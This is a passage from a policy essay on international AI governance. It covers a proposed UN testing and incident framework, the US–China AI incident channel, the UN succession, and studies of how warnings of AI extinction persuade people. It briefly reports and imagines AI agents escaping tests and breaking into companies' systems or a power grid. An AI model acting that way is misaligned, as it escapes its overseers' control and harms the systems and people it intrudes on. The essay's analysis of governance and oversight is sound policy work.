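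A voluntary framework can still be useful. Suppose Singapore's AI safety institute tests a new model and finds that it gives working help with cyberattacks. If Barbados and Singapore use the same test and scale, a regulator in Bridgetown can act on the result without repeating the work, which it lacks the staff and computers to do. Guterres asked for comparable assessments of this kind and for common terminology, as WAM (2026) reported. If both countries also mean the same thing by "serious incident", each will understand the other's warnings.

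The framework also avoids some of the obstacles to a treaty. States could start using it without waiting for ratification or for the most reluctant government, and no country would have to hand an international body authority over its companies. But the framework could not stop any developer from releasing a system, and a developer in a country that ignored it could release whatever that country's own laws allowed.

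"Independent and credible oversight" is the least settled part. Inspectors can only check whether a state or company is meeting its obligations, and a voluntary framework creates none. Guterres may have meant independent testing of models, which companies could accept by contract, or may have hoped states would add obligations later.

| Appeal | Testing | Serious incidents | Oversight | Reported support |
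|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian-Finnish call, 21 September | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluators | Shared reporting | States to explore an institution that enables verification | 32 states and the European Commission |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Common method, with public results where possible | Early warning and notification | Signatories to study a cooperation mechanism | 17 states and 10 developers, or 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders |
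| Proposed UN framework, 23 November | Common approaches and independent evaluation | Reporting across borders | "Independent" and "credible", with no form specified | No list of supporting states |

A year is a short time even for a voluntary text. The General Assembly had not asked for the framework, so no state has to begin work on it. The Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 would be a natural place to start, because its co-chairs must already consult governments on "common understandings" about AI.

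### The US–China dialogue

In September the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, reached a much narrower agreement of their own. Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and promised more talks on AI safety. Xi Jinping visited Donald Trump at the White House four days later, and the United States then announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement reported by The Express Tribune.

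An incident channel lets two governments talk privately and immediately in an emergency, which no UN body is equipped to arrange. If an American company's agent escaped a test and got into a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the United States was attacking them. Over a direct line, Washington could tell them that it was an accident and explain how to shut the agent out. Washington would be very unlikely to share those details with 193 governments, and a Security Council meeting would come too late.

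Each government's main argument against restraint is also one that only the other can answer: if it slowed down, its rival would overtake it. If the two agreed on a limit and could check compliance, the limit would cover most of frontier AI without needing a vote in the Security Council, where each has a veto.

They have not agreed on any such limit. The dialogue commits them to talk, and the channel commits them to warn each other. This helps after something has gone wrong but does not make it less likely that something will.

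The arrangement leaves out all other countries, including those that have already suffered an incident, such as Australia. It also leaves out France, which has a frontier developer, Mistral AI. The published accounts mention no obligation for the United States or China to warn a third country, even if the agent is already inside that country's banks. The two could also agree on terms that suit themselves, such as limits on who else may have the most capable models.

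The Norwegian-Finnish call and the UN framework therefore have value beyond what the two powers could do. A reporting system open to all would protect countries that the incident channel leaves out. The Center on International Cooperation, at New York University, suggests that the separate efforts might eventually come together in the UN's processes. There is little sign of this so far, and Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to the Bridgetown appeal.

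### After Guterres

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the framework. According to Mediafax, Guterres has told reporters that he will advise his successor to pay particular attention to the control of AI. This advice is not binding, and a successor with other priorities could let the framework lapse.

The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a candidate. In the tenth informal poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, had 11 votes in favour and four against. Enikos' *Η Ρεμπέκα Γκρίνσπαν επικράτησε στη 10η άτυπη ψηφοφορία* (2026) reported that two of the four votes against came from permanent members. The ballots are secret, so it isn't known which two. A month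 earlier, La Crítica's *Rafael Grossi tuvo su mejor elección* (2026) had attributed the deadlock to a lack of agreement between Trump and Xi.

Rafael Grossi of Argentina, the head of the IAEA, would bring direct experience of the inspections on which many proposals for AI are modelled. In the same poll, he received seven votes in favour and eight against, including three from permanent members. Nothing suggests that AI decided any of these votes. But every candidate has a reason to be careful about the subject, because campaigning for an AI agency with real powers would risk a US veto.

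The next Secretary-General will also have little money for new institutions. Member states ended 2025 owing a record $1.57 billion to the UN's regular budget, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026). The United States paid $725 million in September 2026 and still owed $1.31 billion. The UN already struggles to pay for its work, so it would need voluntary donations to test AI models or run an incident system. The most likely donors include the governments and companies it would oversee.

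Guterres has refused to stay on as a caretaker after 1 January, according to Patrika's *UN को नहीं मिल रहा नया बॉस!*. The Security Council has chosen a secretary-general late before, picking Kofi Annan on 13 December 1996.

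## Whether warnings of extinction persuade publics and governments

Groups that want a treaty on superintelligence need governments to take the risk of extinction seriously, and many hope that voters will pressure governments to do so. Experiments so far suggest that extinction is among the weakest arguments for getting the public to act on AI. Much less is known about how diplomats respond, because hardly anyone has studied them.

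### Tests on the public

Few people in Britain name AI when asked what is likely to cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked people there to name the three most likely causes in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. It estimated that 9 per cent of British adults would name AI, compared with 58 per cent for climate change and 42 per cent for nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

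Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 adults each answered 15 questions online. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average, so the researchers could rank the messages from these choices.

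Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, this last result held for "all demographics", but in the detailed results existential risk came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24 and fifth in some other groups.

A forced choice of this kind only ranks messages, so someone willing to sign a petition on all six themes would still have to put one last. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a subject. One unpopular message, about a chatbot used as a therapist, pulled down the average for mental health, and a better-written warning of extinction might have done better. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and the paper argues for the strategy that its results support.

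In 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, used a stronger design, a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. It then measured their willingness to act. Extinction came last with 14 points on an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and harm to relationships 38. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The organisation had planned to measure actions as well as intentions because polls showed widespread concern about AI, but few people joined campaigns. It called this difference the "mobilization gap" in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

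Jobs came first in the American test but did only moderately well in the British one. A possible explanation from Trippenbach's focus groups is that people worried about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, so they saw no reason for political action. The two studies agree on extinction despite using different methods in different countries, which is more convincing than either result alone. But both took place before the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

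Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people respond weakly to warnings of extinction because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that nobody has tested these explanations directly for AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did influence public opinion. They answer that millions of its viewers still remembered bombed cities. If they are right, warnings about AI may become more persuasive as people see more incidents.

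A longer argument can also work better than a short message. In March 2026, 89 people completed surveys before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two leaders of MIRI, the group behind the strictest draft treaty. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the respondents' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and a fifth lowered them. The respondents had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Still, an evening of argument and questions is more like a private briefing for officials than a one-line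 message is.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* describes five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. When asked directly about human extinction, participants considered preventing it a priority for society that deserved far more resources. The studies concerned extinction in general, so campaigners on AI must also persuade people that AI could cause it and that a petition would help.

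### From petitions to negotiations

People can sign a petition without giving anything up, but a diplomat who agrees to a limit on AI commits a country to it and usually needs instructions from the capital first. Officials there will want to know what the country would lose, whether its rivals would comply and what it would get in return. None of the experiments covered any of this.

Governments and their publics can respond differently to warnings of extinction. A minister whose job includes preparing for unlikely disasters may take seriously a warning that does not persuade most voters. ControlAI relies on this when it takes its case directly to lawmakers. A frightened public, however, may have little effect on a delegation with orders to protect its country's chip industry.

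Public opinion matters most where a government fears losing votes over an issue. Trippenbach and colleagues expect campaigns about jobs and children to create "policy demand" for measures such as pre-release tests, independent audits and liability rules, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They accept that such campaigns might achieve only age limits on chatbots. The equivalent at the UN would be a pledge on child safety with nothing on frontier models. The experiments cover only the United States and Britain, and no comparable test seems to exist for voters in the developing countries that hold a majority in the General Assembly.

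### What officials have told researchers

There is very little direct evidence from officials. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed civil servants from the British government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission, along with people from companies and civil society. Scepticism and realism were two of the four main themes they identified. But their subject was emerging technologies in general, and they published a year before ChatGPT. *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there’s a problem*, a commentary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, predicts that officials anywhere would answer a question about global catastrophe with "thunderous silence", though this is opinion rather than survey evidence.

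The most relevant survey, a Geneva student project by Ebner and colleagues, had only 17 respondents, some of them diplomats. Fourteen of the 17 rated their worry about catastrophic AI risk at six or more out of ten. One in five respondents, all diplomats, gave below-average scores, citing confidence that governments could manage the risks. With so few respondents, it could easily be chance that only diplomats gave this reason. It could also reflect professional optimism, since diplomats rated their own regions' ability to prepare for AI slightly higher than other respondents did.

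Respondents ranked loss of control as the least severe of the seven listed risks, yet 59 per cent rated its potential impact high or very high. In interviews, however, experts often used "lack of control" in a political sense, to mean that a few companies were directing AI's development without public authorities intervening. This is another reason not to read agreed texts on human control as agreement about the danger.

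Respondents most often chose a lack of political priority as the biggest limit on their ability to prepare. A dramatic warning might raise that priority, though the survey did not test any. Respondents thought cooperation was most feasible on capacity-building, incident reporting and a shared vocabulary of risks, none of which requires a government to believe that AI could cause extinction. They thought it was least feasible on sharing computing power or the details of advanced models.

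The project also examined informal diplomacy, such as dialogues that include companies and campaigners as well as officials. Latin American respondents, apparently nine people, mostly doubted its effectiveness, and four rated it one or two out of five. One interviewee was more positive, saying such meetings helped officials adjust details of regulation that they might otherwise have missed. Gatherings like AI Safety Connect could plausibly have this benefit, but it is much more modest than persuading a state to negotiate a treaty.

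Officials' own explanations provide evidence that the surveys lack. In autumn 2026 both Jonas Gahr Støre and António Guterres cited warnings from AI developers, which suggests that who gives the warning matters a great deal. But the warnings came after real incidents, so one cannot tell how much either would have achieved alone.

### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

Critics suspect the motives of AI companies that warn of extinction. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the Berlin rights group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that tobacco companies fought regulation by demanding more research into present harm, whereas AI executives talk about future harm. He argues that this focus on the future makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

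Kayser-Bril supports this with a sequence of events. Elon Musk and other executives publicly backed a halt to new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction in a speech and moments later praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Months afterwards, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. These events fit his theory but do not establish what the executives intended. He thinks it more likely that they noticed the story was useful than that they planned it together.

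Hoes and Gilardi (2025) give the best reply in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024, they ran three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

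In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi then repeated the measurement with 4,800 people and found no such effect. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

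This is good evidence that such stories do not distract the public, at least in the short term, but weaker evidence about governments. A survey respondent can easily worry about two things at once, whereas a ministry has a limited number of lawyers and a negotiation has a limited number of days. The summit texts are more relevant to governments, and they do not fit the criticism well, because references to bias and human rights disappeared along with references to catastrophe.

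Whether a warning of extinction serves AI companies depends largely on the remedy proposed with it. Voluntary rules would suit the companies, and executives who ask for nothing more deserve suspicion. But a limit on training compute would cost OpenAI far more than a rule against biased hiring software, so it is unconvincing to accuse groups that want such a limit of serving the industry.

### Who speaks for humanity

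The organisations that warn of extinction come mostly from Europe and North America, while most of the people who would have to live with a treaty are elsewhere. Several of these organisations depend on a few wealthy donors. Latin American respondents to the survey by Ebner and colleagues named a lack of resources and limited access to decision-makers as the main obstacles for civil society in their region. A well-funded group can send someone to New York for every consultation, so diplomats may hear its concerns more often than those of larger groups without a travel budget. The research has the same bias, since the Geneva students struggled to recruit African experts and several interviews fell through.

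Defenders can point out that the concern has spread far beyond the organisations. Leading Chinese scientists signed the call for red lines, a think tank in Mumbai wrote the compact on extreme AI risks, and Guatemala's foreign minister proposed limits on self-replicating AI to the Security Council. The source of a group's money also doesn't determine whether its warning is true. If a billionaire pays for a study of an asteroid's path, other astronomers can still check the calculation.

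The criticism has more force against the choice of remedy. People can check the claim that AI might escape control against evidence, but whether to give up better medical software to reduce that danger depends on what they value, and a small group from rich countries has no special authority to decide that. Campaigners can meet this objection by giving developing countries a real part in designing the rules, which MIRI's draft treaty does not do.

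### Security, secrecy and rivalry

A warning that AI could kill everyone also implies that AI will be immensely powerful. A defence ministry may conclude that its country must build it first. It may then classify test results, keep foreign scientists out and treat every safety proposal from a rival as an attempt to slow the country down. Ebner and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that such competition could lead countries or companies to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to AI.

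The best reply distinguishes misuse from loss of control. A country that uses AI to design weapons gains ground on its rivals, but one that loses control of its AI is likely to be among the first victims, so even enemies have a reason to warn each other. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, soon after AI agents had escaped from tests, which lends this view some support. Their rivalry over chips also began long before anyone discussed extinction at the Security Council, so the warnings did not create it.

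But the shared interest depends on both governments believing they might lose control of AI. A government that trusts its own engineers and distrusts its rival's has a reason to race harder. No study seems to have measured whether warnings of extinction make officials more cooperative or more competitive. Advocates should therefore be careful about taking the subject to security bodies, where officials usually think about rivals first. They can lower the risk of encouraging a race by asking for shared incident reports and published test methods instead of a larger role for intelligence agencies.

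### The case for talking about extinction

Safety organisations cite the risk of extinction to argue that states without an AI industry have a stake in how companies elsewhere train their models. If the danger were only biased or faulty products, an American official could reasonably tell other countries to regulate their own markets. But no import rule can protect a country from an event that would kill everyone.

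The second argument is that governments cannot wait for proof of a disaster that would leave nobody to learn from it. The philosopher Price (2024) puts this most simply in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price criticises the journal *Nature*, whose editors urged people in 2023 to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present risks.

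His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in 1986, engineers argued that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its rockets fail. NASA officials objected, managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. The engineers needed to show only that the chance of failure was too high for the lives at stake, not that the seals would fail.

The same reasoning can be put as a multiplication:

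expected deaths = probability of the disaster × number of people it would kill

Price uses commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very rough upper bound on acceptable risk. For an event that would kill all eight billion people, a one in 10 million chance still means 800 expected deaths. In a survey of machine-learning researchers cited by Hoes and Gilardi, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. At that figure, expected deaths are 400 million, not counting future generations. The 5 per cent is informed guesswork, but it would have to be 500,000 times too high for the true risk to meet Price's bound.

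This argument has an obvious problem, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Anyone could demand any sacrifice by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster with a tiny probability. Price accepts the point in general but replies that leading scientists do not consider the probability tiny in this case, though he acknowledges that there are major figures on both sides. He argues that those who want to dismiss the danger carry the heavier burden of proof, because their mistake would do far more harm.

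That is a good reason to investigate the risk, test models and prepare for accidents, which all take little effort compared with the possible loss. It does not by itself justify a 20-year moratorium. Delaying the shuttle would have embarrassed NASA and set back its schedule, whereas a long halt to general AI could mean the deaths of people whom better medicines would have saved. A government also has to ask whether a particular treaty would reduce the danger or merely move the work to another country. Under Price's principle, it takes little to justify paying attention to a risk, but the harms and benefits of each remedy still need to be compared.

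### Whether accuracy requires the word

If the word "extinction" persuades poorly, advocates who believe that AI could cause it can keep using the word and lose part of their audience, or talk about control, jobs and children and hope that the resulting rules will help. The Global Call for AI Red Lines mostly takes the second approach. Its organisers left the word out to keep a broad coalition.

People can be accurate without mentioning the worst outcome in every sentence. A joint text should contain only what its signatories believe, and many people who worry about loss of control do not expect extinction. But someone who tells a diplomat that AI *will* kill everyone, when scientists disagree about whether it could, is misrepresenting the evidence for effect.

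Advocates who avoid the word "extinction" mislead their listeners if knowing the full reason would change the listeners' decision. A diplomat asked to support incident reporting has good grounds to agree whatever the chance of extinction, so an advocate who doesn't mention it conceals nothing important. But a limit on training compute that would keep better models from a developing country for decades makes sense only if the danger is extreme. A health minister told that the purpose is "responsible innovation" cannot judge whether the sacrifice is worthwhile, and may feel deceived on learning what the advocates fear.

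Campaigns that recruit parents through concern about chatbots, and later ask them to support limits on superintelligence, should tell them about the second cause before using their names for it, even if the two causes may share useful rules. For the most demanding proposals, advocates should also use the word "extinction" with governments and say honestly how uncertain its probability is.
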